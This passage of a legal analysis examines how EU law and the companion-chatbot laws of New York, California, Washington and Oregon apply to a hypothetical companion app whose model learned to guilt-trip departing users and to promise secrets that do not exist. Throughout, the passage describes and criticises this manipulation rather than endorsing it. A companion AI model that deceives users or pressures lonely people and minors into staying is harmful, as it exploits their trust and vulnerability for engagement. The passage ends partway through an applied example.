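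Article 25 covers only online platforms, so search features fall outside it. Very large search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, must still assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to users' mental health. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly European users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025, and in early 2026 the Commission was assessing whether to designate it. Designation as a search engine would bring the duties about risk but not Article 25, and it might not extend to conversations unrelated to search. Anyone preparing a complaint about a particular chatbot can first check the Commission's public list of designated services.

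### Whether a conversation is part of the interface

Even if Article 25 binds the company, a guilt-tripping message must also fall within its rules on interfaces. The Act's definition of an interface extends well beyond buttons and menus to any software, including websites and apps, and recital 67 refers to an interface's "functionalities" as well as its structure and design. A companion app's main function is replying to users, so its replies seem to be part of how the company "operates" it.

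The company's best answer is that the law distinguishes an interface from the content on it. If someone posts a sob story on Instagram to get money from strangers, Instagram's interface hasn't manipulated anyone. The examples in Article 25(3) also concern how a service presents choices, not what it says in conversation.

That answer works well for content that other people write, but much less well for replies from the company's own model. A chat app has little interface apart from the chat. If a pop-up reading "Are you sure? Your companion will miss you" counts as part of the interface, it would be strange to exclude the same sentence because it appeared in a chat message. The distinction could still help a company if a user wrote the possessive character, which is another reason to find out where a guilt-tripping message came from.

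### Where Article 25 gives way

Article 25(2) excludes practices "covered by" the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The directive applies to nearly everything a business does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers. If "covered" means only that a practice falls within the directive's scope, Article 25 would cover very little of what a consumer app does. A regulator would prefer to read the exclusion as limited to practices that the directive prohibits, but the wording gives that reading little support.

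Data protection law further narrows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act. If a companion chatbot uses what a user has confided about her divorce to keep her from leaving the app, it is processing her personal data, and the GDPR may apply instead. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025* (2025) cover how the two laws interact, including on interface design. Relying on Article 25 alone in a case against a subscription app would be risky.

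### The cases so far

The Commission has nevertheless enforced Article 25. On 5 December 2025, in its first decision finding a breach of the Digital Services Act, it fined X 120 million euros, including 45 million for the blue verification badge. X let anyone pay for the badge without meaningfully checking who was behind the account, so users could not rely on it to judge whether an account was genuine. The rest of the fine concerned X's advertising database and researchers' access to data. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

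The decision helps a case against a chatbot because the badge deceived people through misleading information, as a false promise in a chat does, rather than through a hidden button. But X had deliberately changed what the badge meant, so the case didn't test whether Article 25 covers behaviour that nobody chose.

In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram used dark patterns in their tools for reporting illegal content, with unnecessary steps that could confuse or discourage people. The Commission has also been examining whether the two services are addictive. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* reported on 9 November 2026 that Meta and TikTok were still under investigation.

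TikTok's case is the closest to the invented app because it concerns features that keep people from stopping. On 6 February 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding against the company over features such as infinite scroll and push notifications. *Beyond Transparency* calls this the first time the EU directly treated addictive design as a violation in its own right. The Commission had already pursued a similar concern in 2024, when TikTok agreed to withdraw a programme that rewarded TikTok Lite users with points for watching videos. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (Isola, 2026) reports that the Commission also opened proceedings against the retailer Shein in early 2026, partly over points and similar rewards for activity.

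The Commission's finding against TikTok is preliminary, so the company can still reply or offer commitments. The finding rests on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce risks, not on Article 25. According to the Commission, TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night. This duty suits unintended manipulation well because it requires companies to look for harmful effects they never planned. However, it applies only to very large services, so it does not help the regulator in the example.

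### The test for unfair commercial practices

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such threshold, and it applies to the hypothetical firm whether or not its app is a platform. A practice can be unfair under the directive because it is misleading, is aggressive, or falls short of professional diligence. In each case, it must be likely to affect a decision by the average consumer. The Commission adapted this average-consumer benchmark for the AI Act.

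A practice is misleading if it contains false information or is otherwise likely to deceive the average consumer, and is likely to lead that consumer to a decision about a product that they would not otherwise have made. The trader's intent is irrelevant. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave a departing customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for, so he paid two providers for overlapping periods. The Court of Justice held that a practice can be misleading even if it results from a mistake and affects only one customer.

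This is about as clear an answer on unintended manipulation as European law offers. An honest clerical error can be misleading, so a false promise that a model learned to make in training can be too. If the app offers a departing user a secret that doesn't exist, the firm can't defend itself by arguing that no one instructed the model to lie.

Guilt trips that make no false claim fit better under the rules on aggressive practices, which cover harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. A firm arguably has such a position when a user has told its companion chatbot her fears and made it her main confidant, but it does not have one when she has used the chatbot for only 15 minutes. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the pleading reply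 kept people only 26 seconds longer than a plain farewell, which is weak evidence of significant impairment.

One factor in judging whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader exploited a misfortune "of which the trader is aware" to influence the consumer. In version B, the firm knew about the guilt trips but not necessarily about any particular user's bereavement. The app may have stored that information in its memory of conversations with the user, and a court would have to decide whether this counts as the firm's awareness. The regulator doesn't have to win that argument, since this is only one of several factors.

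The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. One is explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy unless the consumer buys. A companion chatbot that claims to exist only for its user makes a similar appeal, but it has no livelihood and usually isn't asking for money, so the ban probably doesn't apply. The ban does show that legislators considered some emotional pressure unacceptable even when the consumer can see what the seller is doing.

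If both approaches fail, the regulator can use the general rule on professional diligence, which means the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader. This standard resembles a foreseeability test. The firm would struggle to show such care in version A, and even more so in version B.

*Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice* argues that the directive already prohibits interfaces that use data analytics and behavioural traits to make people spend more time on a service, either as undue influence or under the general rule. On this reading, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act merely complement the directive. The description fits an app trained on session length fairly well, but the article is mainly about content-sharing platforms, and its position goes further than regulators have so far.

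### Applying the test to subscription renewals

In the firm's A/B test, the renewal rate was 4 points higher with the original goodbyes than with plain ones. The directive covers the decision to keep a subscription. If the subscription renews automatically, the relevant decision is whether to cancel. Some people will have forgotten they were paying, but that should be about equally common in both groups, so it can't explain the difference.

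A firm might object that a companion chatbot's goodbye is part of the product, not a commercial practice. A sad novel may lead a reader to buy the sequel, but people don't generally regard the sadness as a sales technique. The objection is reasonable for the chatbot's conversation in general, but weaker for replies that appear just as a user tries to leave. It is weaker still if the firm kept those replies after seeing their effect on renewals.

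A more serious problem is that the average consumer makes the same decision in both groups. The regulator could respond by looking at which subscribers account for the extra renewals. Suppose that among the loneliest tenth of subscribers, 70% renew with the original goodbyes and 45% with plain ones. That tenth would account for 2.5 points of the overall 4-point difference, and the difference among everyone else would be only about 1.7 points. An effect on one in four of the loneliest subscribers is much harder to dismiss than an effect on one in 25 subscribers overall.

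Under the directive, regulators assess a practice by its effect on the average member of a particularly vulnerable group if it is likely to affect only that group, the group is clearly identifiable, and the trader could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect. The directive lists mental or physical infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, but not loneliness. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, however, the list is indicative and vulnerability can depend on circumstances. On either reading, the firm should have expected lonely customers.

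The regulator could also avoid the question of renewals because, under the same guidance, continuing to use a service is a decision that the directive protects. The relevant evidence would then be the extra time people spent in the app. A false promise that keeps a typical user there would be enough, even if she cancelled her subscription the next day. The guidance isn't binding, so a court might want a closer connection to money.

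The regulator has a good case under the directive over the false promises, and a plausible one over the renewals if their effect is concentrated among vulnerable users. A user who lost only 60 euros can still seek compensation or another remedy under national law. In coordinated cross-border cases, the maximum fine available to national authorities must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned. If the firm earns 200 million euros there, that is 8 million, compared with a maximum of 42 million under the AI Act.

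### What Italy fined Replika for

The best-known European penalty against a companion app was for breaches of the GDPR, not manipulation. In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, 5 million euros. The authority had blocked the app in February 2023 over risks to children. It found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not properly identified a legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not check users' ages despite claiming to exclude minors. It also opened a separate inquiry into how the company handled data when training its model.

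The authority didn't have to decide whether Replika's replies undermined anyone's free choice, so the fine is not a precedent for a case about a chatbot that guilt-trips its users. It also shows why a regulator might prefer data protection law, since a missing age check is far easier to prove than a manipulated decision.

The GDPR could in principle go further. *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, an analysis by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), suggests that addictive design may breach the regulation's requirements of fairness, transparency and data protection by design. If the invented app used what people confided in it to choose its guilt-inducing messages, a regulator could argue that this was an unfair use of their data, whatever the firm intended.

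### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Making your online experience fairer*, 2026). It is not yet law, as Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The act would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state.

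Article 10 of the proposal would remove both limits on the current ban on dark patterns. It borrows the wording of the Digital Services Act but applies to every trader with an online interface, and it has no exception for practices that consumer law covers. It forbids interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", so the test is the interface's likely effect. Elsewhere the proposal does refer to knowledge; for example, its limits on personalised prices protect minors only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that they are minors. Article 10 has no such condition, which suggests that a firm's ignorance would be no excuse. Whether a conversation is part of the interface would remain open to argument.

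The proposal also blacklists ten dark patterns. According to Punto Informatico, the list in a leaked draft includes constant pressure to change a choice already made. A single guilt trip after a goodbye might not count as constant pressure, but users often have to say goodbye more than once. If each of the invented app's replies to a goodbye independently has a 30% chance of being manipulative, a user who repeats her goodbye after a guilt trip will face at least two manipulative replies in a row 9% of the time.

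The proposal would also give lonely adults some protection, because its definition of vulnerability includes "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. This might cover a recently widowed user, but probably not someone who is merely bored in the evenings. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the definition as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. They also note that the proposal would write into law the principle that continuing to use a service is a protected decision.

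The proposal is meant to make subscriptions easier to cancel and end unwanted automatic renewals, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). That would help people who forgot they were paying, but not those the companion had persuaded to stay. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be 36 million euros for the invented firm.

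The proposal is milder on addictive design. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to let users turn them off. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, describes the AI features as simulating relationships to encourage continued use. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered but rejected having addictive features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal and Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, both fear a repeat of cookie banners, with users clicking through tiresome settings that protect them little. EUobserver's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* had argued for prohibiting AI companions whose advertising revenue rewards addiction.

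An off switch is a particularly poor remedy for behaviour a model learned by accident. A company knows its app has autoplay, but in version A it doesn't know the app guilt-trips people, so it wouldn't know to offer a switch. In version B it could build one, but only by making the model capable of plain goodbyes, and it would then have little excuse for not giving them to everyone. If one user in ten found and used the switch, the overall rate of manipulative goodbyes would fall only from 30% to 27%. Domínguez de Olazábal also asks whether companies might use the switch as a defence against the general ban on manipulation. Legislators ought to settle that question in the text.

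A separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, would give children stronger protection. Together, the two proposals put "addictive design" into the operative provisions of an EU legislative text for the first time, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The KIDS Act would require providers of AI companions open to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The duty would also cover some general chatbots.

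This test also depends on likely effects rather than intentions, so it would cover both versions of the app. But Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. The invented firm could check a thousand goodbyes before each release. To find out whether a 14-year-old is likely to become dependent, it would need to follow young users for months, and by then some might already be dependent.

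## The companion chatbot laws of New York and California

The first American laws on companion chatbots mainly require notices and a plan for users who mention suicide. It is much easier to check whether a firm has met these requirements than whether a child is becoming dependent. New York's law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025. California's, usually known as SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. Both can apply to the invented app wherever the firm is based, as long as people use it in those states, but neither prohibits the app's guilt trips.

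### Which products count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that a system can meet this definition even if the company did not design it for companionship.

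Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* can mislead because it adds to this definition the condition that a reasonable person could believe they are talking to a human. The statute applies that condition only to one of its notices, so an app whose companion is a cartoon robot called "your AI friend" is still a companion chatbot.

The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier conversations and preferences, asking emotional questions that the user didn't prompt, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The word "and" joins the three criteria, so a chatbot that never asks an unprompted emotional question is outside the law.

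The word "designed" in New York's law raises a minor problem of intent. Suppose a model learned in training to ask users whether they were lonely because the question prolonged sessions. The firm could argue that it never designed the system to do this. The argument is weak if the firm sells the product as a companion, since it plainly designed the relationship and chose the training. It would be stronger for the maker of a homework helper whose model had picked up the same habit. That maker couldn't use the argument in California, where it is enough that the system has the capability.

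Both states exclude bots that do nothing but customer service, such as a bank's bot that explains overdraft fees. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* describes a harder case, a virtual hotel concierge that guests like so much that they keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. If the concierge remembers a guest from last year and will discuss her divorce, the hotel can hardly claim that the bot is used "only for customer service". New York's law would apply only if the concierge also asked her unprompted questions about her feelings.

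California's law excludes a video-game character only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game. An innkeeper that sells potions from a fixed script qualifies for the exclusion, but one built on a general language model that will also talk about the player's exams does not. The law applies to the second innkeeper only if it also meets the main definition. New York has no exclusion for games, so whether its law covers a game character depends on the three features.

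General assistants such as ChatGPT are the most important borderline case. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), its analysis of a later bill, that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. It noted that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. California's exclusion for productivity tools does little to exempt these assistants, because it covers only bots that people use solely for productivity.

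New York's equivalent exclusion is broader. It covers any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which describes much of ChatGPT's use, so the same assistant could be a companion chatbot in California but not in New York. However, the California committee also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend". Because New York's exclusion depends partly on marketing, the company's advertising would be relevant to a complaint there.

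The hypothetical app counts as a companion chatbot under California's law. It also counts as one under New York's, assuming it remembers its users and asks about their feelings without being prompted.

### What an operator has to do

In both laws, the operator is the party that makes the chatbot available to users. Its duties come from offering the product, so they apply whether a guilt trip came from how the operator trained the chatbot or from a character that another user wrote.

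| Duty | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that the chatbot is not human | Every user, at the start of an interaction, but once a day is enough | Every user, if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human |
| Repeat the notice | Every user, at least every three hours of continuing use | Known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use, with a reminder to take a break |
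| Warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | No duty | Every user |
| Have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Before providing the chatbot to anyone | Before letting the chatbot engage with anyone |
| Refer the user to a crisis service | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | When the user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Tell minors that they are talking to AI, whether or not it could mislead them | No separate duty | Known minors |
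| Take reasonable measures against sexual content | No duty | Known minors |
| Publish details of the protocol | No duty | On the operator's website |
| Report to the state | No duty | Every year from 1 July 2027 |

New York set out its duties in the New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) and *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025). When the law took effect, Governor Kathy Hochul described the notifications as a way to interrupt people who use a companion for sustained periods, in an announcement reprinted in Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025).

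An adult in New York who uses the invented app from nine to midnight gets one notice at the start and another after three hours. An adult in California may get neither, because the duty to notify adults applies only if the app would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, and an app that clearly presents itself as AI would not. Neither statute defines "continuing" use, so it is unclear whether a ten-minute break restarts the three hours.

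California's trigger for the first notice is an effect test, since it depends on whether a reasonable person would believe the chatbot is human. A chatbot's claim that it will be lonely tonight might contribute to that belief. But the firm would then only have to display a notice, and the chatbot could keep saying it was lonely.

The two laws also require different crisis protocols. New York's requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or expressions of self-harm in what the user writes, so an operator does not automatically break the law if its software misses an ambiguous message. California's also covers what the chatbot writes, because the protocol must be designed to prevent suicidal or self-harm content from reaching the user. The California statute requires the operator to "maintain" this protocol, and it is debatable whether one that exists on paper but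 rarely works would comply.

This difference matters for one extreme kind of guilt trip, in which the companion replies to a goodbye by threatening to hurt itself. In California, a protocol that didn't cover such replies would arguably be inadequate. In New York, the reply triggers no duty because the user has said nothing about suicide or self-harm. Neither law imposes a duty when the companion uses an ordinary guilt trip, or when a user says she can't stop talking to the app and has missed a week of work.

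California requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts and leave out personal information. The office then publishes the data. These reports are of little use to a regulator interested in manipulation, because they don't cover how the chatbot treats users who aren't in crisis.

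### What it means to know that a user is a minor

New York's Article 47 gives minors and adults the same protection, so an operator doesn't need to know anyone's age. California's extra duties apply only to a user "that the operator knows is a minor", and the statute doesn't define "knows".

The clearest case is a user who enters her date of birth when she signs up. An age signal from her phone should also be enough. Another California law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires app developers to request this signal from the operating system or app store. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that a developer that receives the signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it wilfully ignores the signal.

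An operator's knowledge is harder to establish when a user mentions in a chat that she is in ninth grade. The model can use this information in its replies, and the firm has it on a server, but perhaps no employee has read it. The firm would say that it didn't know. A claimant would reply that a company can't sell a companion that remembers everything its users tell it and then deny knowing what they said. This resembles the problem of whether a firm can intend what its model does. No court seems to have settled the question of knowledge for SB 243.

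California legislators considered changing the law's knowledge standard through SB 300, but the bill's text and official digest described the new standard differently. The amended text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), required "actual knowledge", while the digest above it referred to "constructive knowledge", which usually means that a person should have known. The American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch supported the bill partly because it thought companies would have to act when circumstances suggested that a user was a child. The Assembly moved SB 300 to its inactive file on 30 August 2026, so the law still uses the word "knows".

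SB 300 would also have removed the words "reasonable measures" from the rule on sexual content and required operators to prevent it. Industry groups objected that, because AI systems are probabilistic, a company could then be liable for a single failure whatever safeguards it had. The Assembly committee replied that, if so, this raised serious questions about whether the products were safe for minors. Both points seem right. The change would have replaced a test of reasonable care with an effect test, which is harsh on a careful company but gives it a strong reason not to offer children a model it can't control.

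A newer California law, Adam's Law, will soon make it much less important whether an operator knows that a user is a minor. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. According to Eichen and Leong, operators will have to determine each user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with a much longer list, which includes rules about manipulative replies.

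Adam's Law appears to leave a gap in California's protections for children. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the clause that deletes the old duties has no later starting date, but the new protections for children start only on 1 July 2027. On a literal reading, for the first six months of 2027 neither law will require an operator in California to remind a known minor to take a break. The general notice and the crisis protocol will still apply.

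New York instead left Article 47 unchanged and added a second law. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Hochul signed in October 2026, creates an Article 48 on unsafe chatbot features for minors.

### The ban on unpredictable rewards

Compliance with Article 47 and SB 243 depends mostly on whether the firm displayed a notice, kept a protocol or took reasonable measures, and in California also on whether it knew a user's age. Almost none of the duties depend on what the firm intended, so the result is the same for versions A and B of the invented app. But this is of little use to someone who wants to stop the guilt trips, because a firm can comply with every duty without removing them.

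The July 2025 version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent a companion chatbot from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*. The same requirement applied to "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Another committee's analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243*, called this pattern of rewards a variable reinforcement schedule. Slot machines use the same method, paying out unpredictably but often enough to keep people playing.

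The invented app's promises of a secret might have fallen under the first part. If a random 10% of goodbyes produced such a promise, a user couldn't predict which ones would. The firm could have disputed whether a promise is a reward, especially if the secret never came. It would have had much more trouble with the second part, since a guilt trip that asks someone to stay is an obvious way to encourage more use.

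The clause would also have worked against unintended manipulation. "Reasonable steps" is a standard of care, so the firm would probably have breached it even in version A. The clause's main defect was its breadth. Read literally, it could have covered a language tutor that advised a student to practise every day, which nobody would call manipulation.

The clause was dropped, and the final text contains no rule on rewards or engagement. A California Legislature analysis for the Assembly floor had listed the clause among the bill's major provisions. The next analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), came after amendments on 4 September 2025. It still described the bill as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", but its summary began with the duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial.

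The final text also lacks the regular outside audits that the earlier bill required. Operators now report only the number of referrals, whereas the earlier bill would have made them report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot prompted them. A count of the times a model raised suicide by itself would have been far more useful to anyone investigating what it learned in training.

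### AB 1064 and the other laws of 2025

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in the same session. It would have prohibited companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging a child to self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes its limits as more substantial than SB 243's. Its age rule was also stricter. *Too Much Chatter* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) explains that from 2027 a business would have had to reasonably determine that a user was not a child.

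Newsom vetoed AB 1064. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, he called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but feared that such broad restrictions might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. The bill's wording gave him grounds for concern. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations, and children have five million conversations with it each month, the company can foresee about five such replies a month. The chatbot is therefore foreseeably capable of them, however much the company has done to prevent them. Supporters could fairly answer that a product that encourages self-harm five times a month isn't ready for children.

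The bill didn't require intent, so it would have covered behaviour learned in training. But the examples in the committee's account concern serious harm and sexual content, so an ordinary guilt trip probably wouldn't have counted.

Other states passed narrower laws in 2025. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* reports that Nevada and Utah regulated chatbots in mental health services, while Maine and Utah addressed chatbots that people might mistake for humans. Illinois prohibited AI systems from communicating directly with clients in therapy. These laws affect the invented firm mainly if it advertises its companion as a therapist or lets users think it is a person. Washington and Oregon have since gone further by banning some manipulative techniques by name.

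### Who can sue, and for how much

Under the New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement* (2025), the attorney general can ask a court to stop an actual or imminent violation of Article 47 and can seek civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund. The law gives injured users no private right of action, according to the National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*.

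California's SB 243, by contrast, names no public enforcer, but anyone who suffers "injury in fact" because of a violation can sue. A successful claimant can get a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The fees matter because few lawyers would otherwise take a case worth $1,000. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warns operators of potentially steep damages.

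Suppose the invented app showed no three-hour reminders in 2026, and that each day at least one user in New York stayed on it for more than three hours. If the penalty applies once a day, however many users were affected, the maximum is 365 × $15,000, or about $5.5 million. The attorney general would not have to prove that anyone was harmed.

California's SB 243 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a firm's liability for the same missing reminders could vary about a hundredfold. Suppose a firm knew that a user was 15, and she used its app for just over three hours on two evenings a week for a year without being shown any of the 104 required reminders. If each missing reminder is a separate violation, she could claim $104,000, and 200 users like her could claim $20.8 million. If a year without reminders is a single violation for each user, the 200 could claim only $200,000 in total.

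The 15-year-old would also have to prove that the missing reminders injured her, for example because she would have gone to bed if the app had told her to take a break. The firm could reply that the guilt trips kept her up, and that SB 243 doesn't prohibit those. That defence would be embarrassing and might expose the firm under other laws, but it could succeed against this claim. Neither state's calculation depends on how many manipulative goodbyes she received.

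Adam's Law will add public enforcement in California, with penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

Neither Article 47 nor SB 243 appears to have led to a reported judgment or public enforcement action by early December 2026. In July, the industry groups that opposed SB 300 wrote that SB 243 had not yet been fully implemented, interpreted or enforced. New York may enforce its law first. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws, including the duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), though her office was still hiring for the unit.

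State officials have so far relied on other powers. In October 2026, James and other attorneys general asked a bankruptcy court to require child-safety and privacy protections if Character.AI is sold (*New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). That month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. They sued under their general consumer protection laws, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

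## Laws that ban manipulative engagement techniques by name

In March 2026, the governors of Washington and Oregon signed laws that name particular tactics operators must keep their companion chatbots from using on minors. One is trying to make a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. From 1 January 2027, an operator in either state may break the law if its chatbot acts hurt when a 15-year-old says goodnight. By contrast, California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47 mostly require notices and crisis protocols.

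### What Washington and Oregon prohibit

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight "manipulative engagement techniques". A chatbot uses one of them if it:

- prompts the user to return for emotional support or companionship
- praises her excessively to foster attachment or prolong use
- mimics a romantic partner
- simulates distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when she wants to leave, cut down or delete her account
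- promotes isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot
- encourages her to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults
- discourages breaks or suggests that she needs to return often
- asks for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a shorter list, which covers rewards or affirmations meant to maximise use, emotional reactions to a goodbye, and material misrepresentations about the companion's identity, capabilities or training data. A separate clause covers statements that would lead a reasonable person to believe they were talking to a human, "including" statements that simulate romantic interest or emotional dependence on the user.

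The word "including" in Oregon's law is ambiguous. Legislators may have considered flirting misleading in itself, or they may have meant to cover it only when it misleads. It is therefore unclear whether the law covers a companion chatbot that flirts with a teenager but reminds her in every message that it is software. Washington's ban on mimicking romance does not depend on whether the chatbot misleads the user, so it is easier to apply.

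Both lists protect only minors. Oregon's applies if the operator "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, expects this standard to require companies to act on contextual cues, so a user's remark that she is in ninth grade would probably be enough for the list to apply. Washington's list applies if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors", which the law doesn't define.

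### Intent, effect and reasonable measures

Each ban has two parts, which can require different things. One part describes the forbidden reply, sometimes with a word such as "designed" or "purpose" that suggests intent. The other sets out what the operator must do about such replies. The bans in Washington and Oregon all require the operator to take "reasonable measures" against them, which is a foreseeability test.

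| Provision | Exact words | Test for the reply | Test for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, returning | "Reminding or prompting the user to return" | Effect | Foreseeability |
| Washington, praise | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | Intent, arguably | Foreseeability |
| Washington, romance | "Mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds" | Effect | Foreseeability |
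| Washington, goodbyes | "Simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" | Effect | Foreseeability |
| Washington, isolation | "Outputs designed to promote isolation from family or friends" | Intent, arguably | Foreseeability |
| Washington, secrecy | "Encouraging minors to withhold information" | Effect | Foreseeability |
| Washington, breaks | "Statements designed to discourage taking breaks" | Intent, arguably | Foreseeability |
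| Washington, spending | "Soliciting gift-giving, in-app purchases, or other expenditures" | Effect | Foreseeability |
| Oregon, seeming human | "would lead a reasonable person to believe" | Effect | Foreseeability |
| Oregon, rewards | "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" | Intent | Foreseeability |
| Oregon, goodbyes | "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" | Effect | Foreseeability |
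| Oregon, other appeals at goodbye | "otherwise attempt to arouse guilt or sympathy" | Intent, arguably | Foreseeability |
| Oregon, false claims | "Making a material misrepresentation" | Effect | Foreseeability |

Most entries marked "effect" forbid a kind of output. Violations of these are easier to prove than violations of most effect tests because they depend on what the chatbot wrote, not on what the user did next.

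Washington's legislators put "designed to" in three of the eight clauses and left it out of the other five, including the one on users saying goodbye. Courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate, so a firm would struggle to argue that making a user feel guilty for leaving is banned only if someone designed the chatbot to do it.

Oregon's clause on goodbyes is slightly less clear because it uses the word "attempt". Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, a law firm summary, describes the clause as covering tactics "intended to" prevent a user from leaving, but the statute doesn't use those words. "Attempt" appears only in the catch-all at the end, where its grammatical subject is the companion, not the company. The clause covers a message of simulated loneliness without relying on that word.

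Both bills originally had stricter wording. As first introduced, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2225* (2026) required operators to "prohibit" three techniques. The first version in the Oregon Legislative Assembly said that an operator "may not cause" its companion to use the listed tactics. The change to "reasonable measures" protects a careful firm whose chatbot occasionally uses one of these techniques. In Oregon, it also makes the law clearer about unintended manipulation. A firm that never asked for guilt trips could have argued that it didn't "cause" them, but a duty to prevent them plainly covers behaviour the firm didn't choose.

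### Applying the table to the app's goodbyes

Suppose the invented app is still on sale in January 2027, and a user the firm knows is 15 says goodbye to it once a day. Guilt trips make up 20% of the app's replies to goodbyes, and 10% of the replies promise a secret that doesn't exist.

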